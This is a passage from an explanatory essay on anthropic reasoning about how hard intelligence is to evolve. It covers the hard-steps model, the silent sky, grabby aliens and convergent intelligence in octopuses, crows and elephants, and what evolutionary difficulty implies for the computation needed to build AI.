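| Microfossils | 3.465 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Disputed carbon in zircon | 4.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 | 5.6 |

So the new date does favour fast life, but whether it counts as strong evidence depends on how many hard steps came later.

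Life's early start on Earth is almost no evidence about $p$, the fraction of living planets that produce general intelligence. If life starts easily, there are more living planets, but $p$ concerns only what happens on them afterwards. Kipping's rates for the origin of life and of intelligence are independent, so a high rate for one is no reason to expect a high rate for the other. An earlier origin of life also means evolution took longer to get from the first cells to us.

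### The pessimistic reading of the same dates

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, apply the same reasoning to a longer chain. They consider up to four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. Each has its own constant rate $\lambda_i$ and its own observed wait $t_i$, and all $n$ of them have to finish within the window:

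$$\text{likelihood}=\frac{\prod_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i}}{P(\text{all } n \text{ transitions within } T)}.$$

As in Carter's model, the rates cancel when they are all very small, and the likelihood approaches $n!/T^n$. It therefore stays above zero even if the transitions take a trillion times longer than the window on average. Fast rates have a low likelihood, because a transition with an average wait of 10 million years would be very unlikely to take a billion.

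For each average wait, their prior gives equal probability to every tenfold range, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to an extremely long limit. The table shows the probability they assign to a planet like Earth having at least a given chance of completing the whole chain in time.

| Transitions included | At least 1%, before the dates | At least 1%, after the dates | At least one in $10^{12}$, after the dates |
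|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, nuclei, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Life, nuclei, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

These figures depend heavily on two choices. One is the upper limit on the average wait, which the paper gives as $10^{10}$ billion years. With that limit, the combined chance of two transitions could never be below $10^{-19}$, yet the paper gives a 32% probability that it is below $10^{-24}$. The published numbers fit a limit of around $10^{20}$ billion years much better. With the stated limit, the 2.6% in the table would be between 7% and 10%.

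The other choice is how many transitions to include. Each transition has its own independent prior, so splitting evolutionary history into more transitions makes intelligence look rarer even before the dates are considered. In the table, this alone lowers the probability that intelligence has at least a 1% chance of arising from 42% to 18%. Placing a single prior on the whole chain would not produce this drop.

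Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested the idea that oxygen caused the delay. They set the chance of the last two transitions to zero until the air or the land was ready for them. Fast rates then became much more probable, but rates that give intelligence less than one chance in $10^{12}$ still held more than 60% of the probability. They note that multicellular life arose independently more than forty times, so it cannot be extremely difficult. For a transition that happened only once, an earlier date would usually not rule out extreme difficulty. Even fossils of nucleated cells from 3 billion years ago would leave average waits of more than a trillion years possible. Evidence of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable, however, would show that the origin of life is not extremely rare.

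### Where the authors part

They agree that the dates cannot exclude very slow rates. For the origin of life, Brewer and colleagues make this explicit by splitting the likelihood into three factors: that observers exist anywhere, that they live at our date, and that life on their planet began as early as ours did. An analysis that Brewer published in 2008 used only the last factor, and a simplified version of Kipping's uses the last two. The two are compatible, since they differ only in which facts they treat as already known. If life began half a billion years after Earth formed, the last factor is never more than 3.3 times as high as the value it approaches for very slow rates. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start does not rule out pessimistic possibilities. (The factor for observers existing at all comes from their Full Indexical Conditioning.)

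The two sides disagree about how much prior probability to give very slow rates. The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of about 6 in ten million that an event happens on fewer than one in $10^{12}$ planets like Earth. The prior that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for two transitions gives 34%. The dates can do little to resolve this disagreement because the likelihood is almost flat at such slow rates.

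Kipping calls his prior objective because nobody has to choose its limits. That is an advantage, but the prior also makes it nearly certain that the event isn't extremely rare, and nobody understands the origin of life or intelligence well enough to justify that. A prior over powers of ten represents this ignorance better, even though its limit is arbitrary. The safest conclusion from the dates is a moderate preference for fast abiogenesis and practically no change in beliefs about how slow the later steps were.

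### A silent sky

The absence of visible aliens is evidence from outside Earth. The Galaxy has billions of planets, many older than ours, so if even a small fraction had produced lasting civilisations, we might expect to see some sign of them. This puzzle is usually called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked where everybody was.

The usual way to estimate how many detectable civilizations there should be is the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of suitable places by a chain of fractions, such as the fraction with life and the fraction of those that produce detectable technology. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how uncertain the guesses are. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew attention in 2018 to how this uncertainty multiplies across the factors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that published estimates for the origin of life,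 and for complex life after it, each span about 100 orders of magnitude.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and that three factors determine how many visible civilisations they produce: the chance that life starts, the chance $p$ that it leads to intelligence, and the chance that an intelligent species becomes visible to us. Each factor could be anywhere between $10^{-10}$ and 1, with belief spread evenly over the powers of ten. The average for each factor is then about 0.04, and multiplying the three averages by a billion planets gives 82,000 visible civilisations. But there is an 88% probability that the factors' actual values give an expected number below one. The average is large because of the few cases in which all three factors are high.

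Someone with these beliefs should not be puzzled that we see no aliens, and that observation should hardly change their mind. But someone who applied the Jeffreys prior to $p$ would give only a one in 50,000 chance that $p$ is below one in a billion, so they would need some other explanation for why we see none. Perhaps life seldom starts, civilisations seldom last, or we have not looked carefully enough.

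Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for everything that stands between dead matter and a civilisation spreading through space. The absence of visible aliens is evidence about how hard the whole filter is to pass, but not about which steps are hard. The difficulty could be behind us, in the origin of life or the evolution of intelligence, or ahead of us, in something that stops civilisations from expanding.

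For this reason, fast abiogenesis can even lower our estimate of $p$. In the example, the probability that $p$ is below one in 100,000 starts at 50%. If we take the absence of visible aliens to mean that the expected number of visible civilisations is below one, this probability rises to 56%. If we then learn that life starts on almost every suitable planet, it rises to 71%, because the two remaining factors must together explain the absence. The change would be smaller for someone who thinks civilisations could be common without our noticing.

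### Why we might be early

Hanson and colleagues use the date at which we live and the absence of visible aliens to estimate how many civilisations there are. In Carter's model, the chance of intelligence grows as the time available raised to the power of the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth therefore has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. Hanson and colleagues combine this model with estimates of when stars form and find that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us among the earliest 11% of advanced life.

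The "grabby aliens" model offers an explanation for why we appeared so early. In this model, some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop new civilisations like ours from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours can't arise late in the lives of long-lived planets. They have to evolve early, while their regions are still empty.

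The model has three unknowns, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from a different fact:

- The number of hard steps in Earth's history tells them how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. They use a power of 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- Our own date tells them when grabby civilisations typically begin, on the assumption that we could soon start one and that our date is a random draw from all such beginnings.
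- The empty sky tells them how fast these civilisations expand.

We could see an empty sky even if there are many civilisations, provided they expand at close to the speed of light. Such civilisations arrive soon after their light does, so they already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen, and newly evolved observers usually see nothing. If they expanded slowly, we would see their regions as huge patches in the sky long before they arrived. Expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light therefore fit our empty sky poorly.

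Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between $10^5$ and $3 \times 10^7$ galaxies, and that we would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Their galaxy count includes small galaxies, and the average is about $10^8$ stars per galaxy, so there is one grabby civilisation for every $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{15}$ stars. If one star in ten has a living planet, and one intelligent species in a thousand becomes grabby, $p$ is between about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ and $10^{-9}$, which is very low but still far higher than under Hard Intelligence.

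Intelligence could be more common if nearly all civilisations stay quiet. Under the model, we should expect even one other civilisation in our Galaxy's past only if there are more than ten thousand quiet civilisations for every grabby one. We should expect one to be active now only if that ratio is more than ten million to one, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. Westby and Conselice's estimate of 36 civilisations now sending signals, each for about 100 years, would fit the model only if fewer than one civilisation in three trillion ever expanded.

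Hanson and colleagues' argument depends on our date being puzzling, and there are other possible explanations for it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from a similar observation about long-lived red dwarf stars, but infer that their planets must be at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than Earth. Tidal locking and stellar flares are possible reasons. Hanson and colleagues reply that such problems matter much only if advanced life has to follow a path like Earth's, and that many of them hardly matter on ocean-covered planets. Studies of red dwarf planets could help settle this. The puzzle also becomes much weaker if Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, because a long-lived planet's extra time then adds little to its chances of producing intelligent life.

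The estimate also assumes that our date is typical. We cannot test this assumption by observing that the sky is empty, because a universe with no expanding civilisations would look the same. Anyone who doubts that our date is a random draw can still use the absence of visible aliens to limit how common slowly expanding, visible civilisations are, but has no basis for the lower end of the estimate of $p$.

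## What other intelligent animals show

The dates of events in Earth's history and the lack of evidence for alien civilizations are consistent with intelligence being almost arbitrarily hard to evolve. Other intelligent animals could help narrow the range of possible difficulty, because we could exist without them. In this section, a change is difficult if it is unlikely to happen on a planet that has already reached the preceding stage.

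Observers always find that every change their intelligence required happened on their own planet, however improbable it was, but they have no such guarantee about other branches of the tree of life. Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, concludes that we can argue that an evolutionary step is probable only if it happened outside our own ancestral line. Even then, the argument covers only planets where evolution had already reached the point where the two lines split. Steps that happened only among our ancestors could be so rare that they have occurred on no other planet we can see. Page suggests looking at traits that octopuses evolved independently of us.

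In the earlier example, finding echolocation on Earth multiplied the odds that it is common by 100. The same reasoning applies to minds like a crow's. Let $r$ be the fraction of planets with observers on which such a mind also evolves outside the observers' own line. With the same prior over powers of ten, finding one example raises the probability that $r$ exceeds 0.1 from 1/30 to 0.9. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our own existence cannot raise the corresponding probability for $p$, the fraction of living planets that produce general intelligence.

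Echolocation is a slightly biased example, because people chose it after seeing that bats and dolphins have it. If there are a thousand possible abilities that each evolve on 1% of planets, a typical planet has ten of them, and its inhabitants could pick any of the ten and wrongly conclude that it evolves on most planets. This bias matters less for intelligence, because we would have looked for it in other animals anyway.

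### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom discuss three groups of animals whose lines split from ours at very different times.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago | making tools, passing on ways of using them, deceiving rivals to protect hidden food |
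| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | tool use, a sense of number, empathy, recognising themselves in a mirror |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and nematodes and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes them unscrewing jar lids and carrying shells as shields. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that puts elephants on a level with the non-human great apes.

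Three separate successes are much stronger evidence than one. If planets with observers had an average of 0.01 other lineages that reached this level, the chance of finding at least three on such a planet would be about one in six million. If the average were three, the chance would be 58%, about 3.5 million times higher. This comparison holds only if each lineage's success depended on separate chance events.

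Each animal is also evidence only about the period since its line split from ours. Elephants are evidence about the last 100 million years, crows about the last 300 million, and only octopuses about anything earlier. Chimpanzees resemble us more than any of these animals do, but they are weaker evidence about how difficult intelligence is to produce, because they probably inherited most of theirs from an ancestor we share.

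### Whether birds and mammals built their brains separately

The evidence from crows depends on whether the last common ancestor of birds and mammals already had the brain circuits that complex thought requires. Quanta Magazine dates this lizardlike animal to 320 million years ago. If it had the circuits, they evolved once, on our line, and the selection effect could hide how unlikely that was. If birds and mammals evolved them separately, they can't be extremely hard to evolve from such a starting point.

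In mammals, reasoning takes place in the neocortex, a sheet of neurons arranged in six layers. Birds' neurons lie in clumps instead, and for the first half of the 20th century anatomists assumed that birds were not very clever. In the 1960s Harvey Karten mapped the circuits in pigeon brains and found that one of these clumps, the dorsal ventricular ridge, is wired much like the neocortex. He concluded that both groups had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, a view that *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* calls the "equivalent cell hypothesis". Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a region that all vertebrate brains have. He concluded that they had evolved independently.

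In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that bear on this dispute. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025), examined how the pallium develops in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos. It used single-cell RNA sequencing, which shows which genes are active in individual cells, to work out when and where each type of neuron forms. The finished circuits looked very similar, as Karten had observed. But the neurons formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions, as one would expect if Puelles was right.

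In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues used the same technique to make an atlas of the cells in the chicken pallium, and compared it with those of mice and reptiles. They report that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that the types of excitatory neuron have diverged outside the regions around the hippocampus. So birds and mammals make similar circuits out of partly different cells. They also found that neurons from different parts of a bird embryo can mature into the same type. This somewhat weakens Puelles's argument, since neurons that originate in different places need not be of different types.

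The third study, by Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues, used deep learning to compare stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop. Mice, chickens and humans share some of these stretches.

Specialists disagree about whose theory the results support. Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary for *Science*, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. The most important finding for estimating difficulty is that two lineages seem to have evolved complex circuits independently, which makes it unlikely that evolving them from a simple pallium required extraordinary luck. Tosches thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. If she is right, evolution found a similar one twice, so having few workable designs need not make the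 search hard.

Both lineages, however, inherited the pallium, the inhibitory neurons and some of the DNA that controls development from their common ancestor. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* describes a proposal that some regions of the bird brain have similar gene activity because each evolved to use similar developmental programmes. Complex circuits may have been easy to evolve twice because the parts that were hard to evolve already existed.

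### Luck in a shared ancestor

Eyes show how shared ancestry can mislead. Image-forming eyes evolved many times, but all animals with eyes inherited light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the genes that control eye development, such as PAX6, from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom warn that intelligence could be similar. Neurons seem to have evolved only once, and some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may have been essential for every intelligent animal. If that feature took extraordinary luck, a single lucky event explains the intelligence of octopuses, crows, elephants and humans, and the factor of 3.5 million no longer applies.

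The structures octopuses think with look nothing like ours, although both consist of neurons. If a lucky feature of our common ancestor helped both lineages become intelligent, it can't be the pallium or anything else that only vertebrates have. It would have to be in the neurons themselves, or in something equally basic that both lineages kept. It also can't have been enough for intelligence on its own, because nematodes and earthworms inherited it too.

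The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago could be a more recent common cause. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), a paper on the evolutionary value of intelligence, cites evidence that mammals' brains grew larger after the impact, as they spread into niches the dinosaurs had left. If dinosaurs had been keeping more intelligent animals from evolving, then the impact allowed crows, elephants and humans to evolve. It would have had to be severe enough to remove the dinosaurs, but not so severe that it killed every lineage from which intelligence could evolve.

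This may weaken the evidence from crows and elephants, but probably not by much. Earth has had five major mass extinctions in about 450 million years. Even if observers need one to exist, that would not explain the other four, so such shocks are probably common on planets like ours, though few of them may favour larger brains. It is also unclear whether an impact would have affected octopuses in the sea in the same way, and soft-bodied animals leave little evidence of how their brains changed. Finally, the need for a lucky impact, like a shortage of oxygen on other planets, could make $p$ small without making good brain designs hard to find.

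### From a crow's mind to a human one

In his slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that the evidence from other animals leaves open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. There may be a hard step between minds like those of crows or chimpanzees and ours. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Observers would find such a design in their own past even if it were very rare.

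To use animals as evidence, we also have to assume that their intelligence is the kind that can develop into ours. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to chess programs, which beat the best human players using methods that don't carry over to other tasks. Octopuses and crows may likewise have reached a high level with a kind of intelligence that can't develop into ours.

The similar circuits in crows are some evidence against this. Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one, so the bird's design is hardly poor. But the circuits do differ. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, neurons that receive sensory signals in the bird's dorsal ventricular ridge connect directly to the striatum, a region involved in preparing movements. Birds also have more feedback between some types of neuron. Nobody knows whether these differences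 would matter in a bird with a much larger brain. There is more reason for doubt about octopuses, whose brains are far less like ours.

### Why no other species reached our level

No other living species has human-level intelligence, though one might expect several to have it if it were easy to reach from the level of a crow or an elephant. However, humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will find no equals on their own planet, even if that level is easy to reach.

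*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Suppose that once the first human-level species appears, the average wait for another lineage to produce one is 10 million years, which is very short in evolutionary terms. The chance that a second appears within 300,000 years is then only 3%. The absence of a second such species therefore favours extreme difficulty over this easy case by a factor of 1.03. Even with an average wait of one million years, the factor is only 1.35. It is better evidence that no species reached human-level intelligence before us, but this is the same evidence as our late arrival, which the hard-steps argument already uses.

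Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, or among primates generally, before humans displaced the others. Researchers still debate whether our species displaced the Neanderthals. Neanderthal intelligence would be weak evidence that intelligence evolved more than once, since both species may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Mills and colleagues add that an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no trace that geologists could recognise.

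Mills and colleagues also question whether there is a sharp difference between humans and other animals to explain. Crows use tools, and wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes follow another animal's gaze. They quote a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. On this view, humans have more of the same abilities, so the origin of humans need not have been a hard step.

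Precursors in other animals make it less likely that any single ability is extremely hard to start evolving, but they don't show that one species can easily develop all of them to a human degree. Mills and colleagues list eight features often treated as marks of human-like intelligence, including theory of mind (understanding what others think) and language. If each reached the human level in one lineage out of ten, independently of the others, all eight would do so together in one lineage out of 100 million. The real odds are probably much better, because abilities that help each other tend to evolve together. Still, getting from a precursor to the human level can be hard even when the two differ only in degree, and human language may also differ in kind.

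### Intelligence that does not pay

Alternatively, human-level intelligence may be rare because natural selection seldom favours it. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Klotz argues that this is wasteful in a stable environment, where simple responses are good enough. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. Klotz also cites a study that found that mammals with larger brains, which have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, have a higher risk of extinction.

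How long a lineage lasts is a poor measure of how strongly selection favours intelligence. Selection acts mostly on differences between individuals, so a trait that helps individuals can spread even if it makes the species more likely to die out. Klotz recognises this distinction and cites a study in which birds with relatively large brains were less likely to die in the wild. The survival of horseshoe crabs shows that a lineage can last without intelligence, but it isn't evidence that slightly more intelligent horseshoe crabs would have had fewer offspring.

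A better argument is that the drawbacks of a larger brain can nearly cancel its benefits. If a somewhat larger brain raises an animal's reproductive success by 2% but its drawbacks lower it by 1.9%, the net advantage is 0.1%, and a small change in diet or predators could turn that into a disadvantage. Evolution could then leave brains the same size for millions of years, even if better designs were only a few mutations away.

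If this explanation is right, the many lineages that never became highly intelligent were under little selection to do so, and they are not evidence that intelligent designs are hard to find. Here too, $p$ could be small even if good designs are common. Octopuses, crows and elephants show that selection has favored intelligence often enough for it to reach their level several times. We have no such evidence for the step from their level to ours, so either weak selection or a hard search would fit what we observe.

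### Where extreme difficulty could still lie

The table divides our ancestry since the first life by which intelligent animals can test each part.

| Part of our ancestry | Animals that test it | What could still be extremely hard |
|---|---|---|
| First life to the wormlike ancestor, at least 560 million years ago | none | complex cells, animals, neurons |
| Wormlike ancestor to the lizardlike one, about 320 million years ago | octopuses | the basic vertebrate brain, if octopus minds are too different from ours to count |
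| Lizardlike ancestor to minds like an ape's | crows, and elephants for the last 100 million years | little, if their minds are similar enough to an ape's |
| Minds like an ape's to human minds | none | language, or the full combination of human abilities |

Ruling out the middle of this history lowers the probability of Hard Intelligence, but not by a large factor. Suppose someone gives Hard Intelligence a probability of 50%, divided equally among three places where the difficulty might lie: before the wormlike ancestor, between that ancestor and minds like those of crows and apes, and between those minds and ours. If the evidence from octopuses and crows completely rules out the second possibility, the probability of Hard Intelligence falls to 40%. Someone who had put all the difficulty in the middle would have to give up Hard Intelligence, while someone who had put it all in the origin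 of neurons or language would have no reason to change their mind.

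## Whether difficulty for evolution means difficulty for engineers

Intelligent life would be equally rare whether the hardest step was the origin of complex cells or the origin of language. The two cases are very different for engineers, because a computer doesn't need cells. In this section, something is difficult for evolution if few planets with life produce it (for general intelligence, if $p$ is small), and difficult for engineers if building it takes a lot of computation or many failed designs.

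Something can be hard for evolution but easy for engineers, or the reverse. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) adds the wheel, which is simple to design but seems to have evolved only once, in the rotating tails of bacteria. Self-copying cells, by contrast, are easier for evolution than for engineers. Hannun doubts that human-like intelligence resembles either flight, which evolved four times, or the wheel. Such intelligence evolved only once, and nobody finds it simple to design.

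### Steps an engineer can skip

The table sorts the usual candidates for hard steps by whether an engineer has to repeat them.

| Candidate step | What it provided | Does an engineer have to repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Life and the genetic code | reliable copying of information | no, computers already do this |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | energy for large, active animals | no, computers run on electricity |
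| Complex cells | energy for larger cells and genomes | probably not |
| Sexual reproduction | new combinations of useful genes | no, though a program can imitate it |
| Animals | many cells working together | no, computers already combine many parts |
| Neurons | units that signal and learn | perhaps, if simple models leave out something essential |
| Learning rules and brain organisation | learning from experience | yes, in some form |
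| From ape to human | language and general reasoning | yes, in some form |

The first row includes Eigen's paradox. Without machinery to correct copying errors, a genome has to stay short or mutations will ruin it, but the instructions for that machinery don't fit in so short a genome. Programmers don't face this obstacle when they copy files, however unlikely early life was to overcome it.

Complex cells are a similar case. Hannun summarises the biochemist Nick Lane's argument that they arose from an extremely unlikely merger of two simple cells. A bacterium produces energy at its outer membrane, so its supply grows with its surface area while its needs grow with its volume. If its diameter doubles, it has half as much energy for each unit of volume. After the merger, one cell's descendants produced energy inside the other, which allowed cells to support much larger genomes. If Lane is right,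 this one event could make $p$ extremely small. But the merger solved a problem of energy supply, and engineers can already supply a computer with electricity.

Suppose one living planet in $10^{20}$ produces intelligence, and the merger accounts for a factor of $10^{18}$ in those odds. Engineers who start with something like neurons then face odds of only one in a hundred.

Neurons are harder to classify. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons predict the behaviour of real ones impressively well, but may still have subtle flaws that matter. If they do, engineers can examine real neurons, and Shulman points out that animal nervous systems are easier to study and dissect than human ones. He also concludes that if the hard steps all came early, human-level machines might arrive with little warning after machines as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee.

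Skipping the early steps may also have a drawback, because evolution improved its own method of search along the way. DNA controls a network of genes that builds the body, rather than listing the body's parts, so a small mutation can change many parts in a coordinated way. Hannun expects programs that specify every part separately to work poorly for complex designs. An engineer who starts at a later stage has to supply a good substitute for these inherited methods or let the program evolve them.

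Hannun describes this choice as a trade-off. Let $A(S)$ measure how much the designer's assumptions narrow the range of possible results when the search begins at stage $S$, and let $T(S)$ be the computation needed from there. The best starting point is

$$S^* = \arg\min_S\,[A(S)+T(S)].$$

A simulation that begins with little more than simple physics makes few assumptions, but most of its computation would produce nothing of interest. Starting with a fixed neural network needs far less computation, but the designer may already have excluded every design that would work. Hannun favours starting in between, with something comparable to the first large multicellular organisms, and leaving the rules for reproduction and development free to evolve further. The formula can't determine the best starting point, since $A$ and $T$ have no common unit and the answer depends on how one scales them. His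 suggestion also relies on his rough judgement of organisms' complexity at each date.

### Whether engineers search better

In the steps they can't skip, engineers can choose what to select for, so they don't have to search for better immune systems, for instance. Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection makes no use of similarities between mutations. If 99 changes to the same part of a gene have all been harmful, the hundredth is as likely to occur as before, whereas an engineer could stop trying such changes.

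Engineers may have a greater advantage in being able to reward partial success. Moravec's method of settling a few parts at a time works only if some test can show that those parts are right while the rest are still missing. Natural selection provides such a test only when a half-finished design helps an animal reproduce. Otherwise, the whole design has to appear at once. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could set a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder, or encourage more exploration when progress stops. Either could make a step that was hard for evolution easy for engineers. But to design the series, engineers have to know what a partly built general intelligence can do, and they could easily reward abilities that don't lead to general intelligence.

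Engineers also have far fewer trials and much less time. Hannun notes that a child becomes intelligent within a few years, using a genome that took nearly four billion years to evolve. The second period is about $10^9$ times as long as the first. Even if a child's learning achieves much more per operation than natural selection does, engineers probably also have to replace much of what evolution contributed. They also have to supply an environment. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) thinks this could raise the total computation by many orders of magnitude.

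Foresight can also mislead engineers. Researchers tend to follow trends and refine methods that already work, and Hannun warns that this can leave a field stuck on a design that small changes no longer improve. Evolution gets stuck too, and Shulman and Bostrom think people are better than evolution at trying something new. Hannun also wrote in 2021 that human design usually beat evolutionary algorithms in machine learning, which is some evidence that foresight helps more than it hurts.

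Shulman concludes that evolution's success sets an upper bound on difficulty, and that the task should be much easier for engineers than that bound implies if intelligent search is much faster than evolution. He adds that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem. The conclusion also requires that evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck.

### Correcting for luck

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the forecaster Ege Erdil asks how much such luck should raise the evolution anchor. The obvious correction is to multiply the anchor by $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of planets that succeed. If only one planet in $10^{20}$ succeeds, his figure of $10^{45}$ FLOP becomes $10^{65}$.

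A commenter objected that $N$ separate searches are usually worth much less than one search that runs $N$ times as long, and Erdil agreed that multiplying by $1/p$ is too pessimistic. Hanson's example of five locks shows why. About one person in ten thousand opens all five within an hour, so if each person gives up after an hour and a newcomer starts again, one success takes about 10,000 hours of work. Someone who keeps going needs 111 hours on average, the sum of the average times for the five locks, because they only have to open each lock once.

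In the hard-steps model, the chance of success by time $T$ grows as $T^n$ while it remains small, where $n$ is the number of hard steps. Running $N$ planets for time $T$ multiplies the chance by $N$, but running one planet for $NT$ multiplies it by $N^n$. To bring a probability of $p$ close to 1 on a single planet, the time must therefore increase by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/n}.$$

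Erdil takes $p$ from the "grabby aliens" model. If expanding civilisations begin about a billion light-years apart, there is roughly one in each cube a billion light-years on a side, which he says contains $10^{20}$ planets. With ten hard steps, the time has to increase by a factor of only $10^{20/10}$, or 100. With a single hard step, it has to increase by a factor of $10^{20}$, because there is no intermediate success to build on and one long search is no better than many short ones.

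His count of planets seems too high. Lacki's estimate of $10^{21}$ rocky planets in the observable universe implies only about $2 \times 10^{15}$ in that volume, which would reduce the factor for ten steps from 100 to about 35. A larger problem is that the $T^n$ rule holds only while the run is much shorter than the average wait for each step, and a run long enough to make success likely can't be that short. The table uses Erdil's $p$ of $10^{-20}$ and gives the running time, measured in habitable windows, first as calculated by the rule and then as the average under two ways of dividing the difficulty among the steps.

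| Hard steps | By the $T^n$ rule | If all steps are equally hard | If every step but one takes ten windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 3 | 5 million | 8 million | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 6 | 2,200 | 4,300 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 100 | 220 | 28,000 |

If the steps are equally hard, the rule is wrong by no more than about a factor of two. If one step is much harder than the others, it takes up nearly all the time, and the rule can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The dates of the steps on Earth would look the same in both cases. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to Erdil a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which matches three or four equally hard steps.

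Try-once steps, which succeed or fail immediately and for good, are worse still. If a planet gets only one chance at a suitable kind of nervous system and misses it, running evolution there for longer doesn't help, and the search has to start again on another planet. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could conceivably run into similar dead ends, although people find it easier than evolution does to abandon one design and adopt another. Disasters, which a simulation could leave out, would also limit a very long run on a real planet, because the chance of avoiding them falls exponentially with time while the chance of completing the steps grows only as a power of time.

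The correction also depends on which steps an engineer can skip. Suppose there were five equally hard steps and $p$ is $10^{-20}$. Each step then takes about 3,800 windows on average, so an engineer who has to repeat only the last one needs about 3,800 windows rather than 19,000. If the last step accounts for nearly all the improbability, skipping the first four hardly helps. With only one step left, a longer run has no advantage over many short ones. Erdil makes a similar distinction. Luck in the origin of life would not matter to AI researchers, who already have the equivalent, but luck in the change from ape to human could mean that AI takes far more computation than they will ever have.

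All these figures depend on the estimate that one planet in $10^{20}$ succeeds. In an infinite universe, observers would exist even if $p$ were $10^{-1000}$, and ten equally hard steps would then need more than $10^{100}$ windows. Erdil recognises this problem and doubts that any correction that keeps growing with the number of planets can avoid it. The grabby aliens model limits how lucky we could have been, but only if the date at which we appeared is typical, which we can't check. Without an independent limit on luck, evolution's example gives no upper bound on the computation engineers might need.

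### A rare core in an ordinary brain

Erdil suggests that the change from ape to human was too quick to be a hard step, but that doesn't follow if the step had been possible long before it happened. The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy described how this might work in a mid-2010s blog post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*.

Kosoy divides human intelligence into two modules. Ordinary selection can improve the easy module, E. The hard module, H, contains most of the complexity, and evolution found it only through extraordinary luck. Until then, our ancestors had an early version of E connected to h, a crude substitute for H that worked in a narrow range of situations. Once H replaced h, selection quickly adapted E to it. The rapid changes that separate us from chimpanzees would then have come from ordinary selection after the hard step.

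Such a step would be hard to see in the fossil record because skulls show how large a brain was but not which algorithm it used. Gradual improvements to E could look like smooth brain growth both before and after H appeared. Intelligent animals would not test the model either, since a crow could have an excellent E and its own version of h.

Kosoy acknowledges that it would count against the model if an important part of E had evolved shortly before the supposed hard step. The best candidate is hands, which the post dates to about 100 million years ago. If H was useful only to an animal with hands, it evolved within 100 million years of becoming useful. Kosoy compares this with the 600 million years for which Earth will still have trees, and finds the ratio too large to rule the model out. With five hard steps, the chance of so short a gap is about 9%, so the dates count slightly against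 this version of the model.

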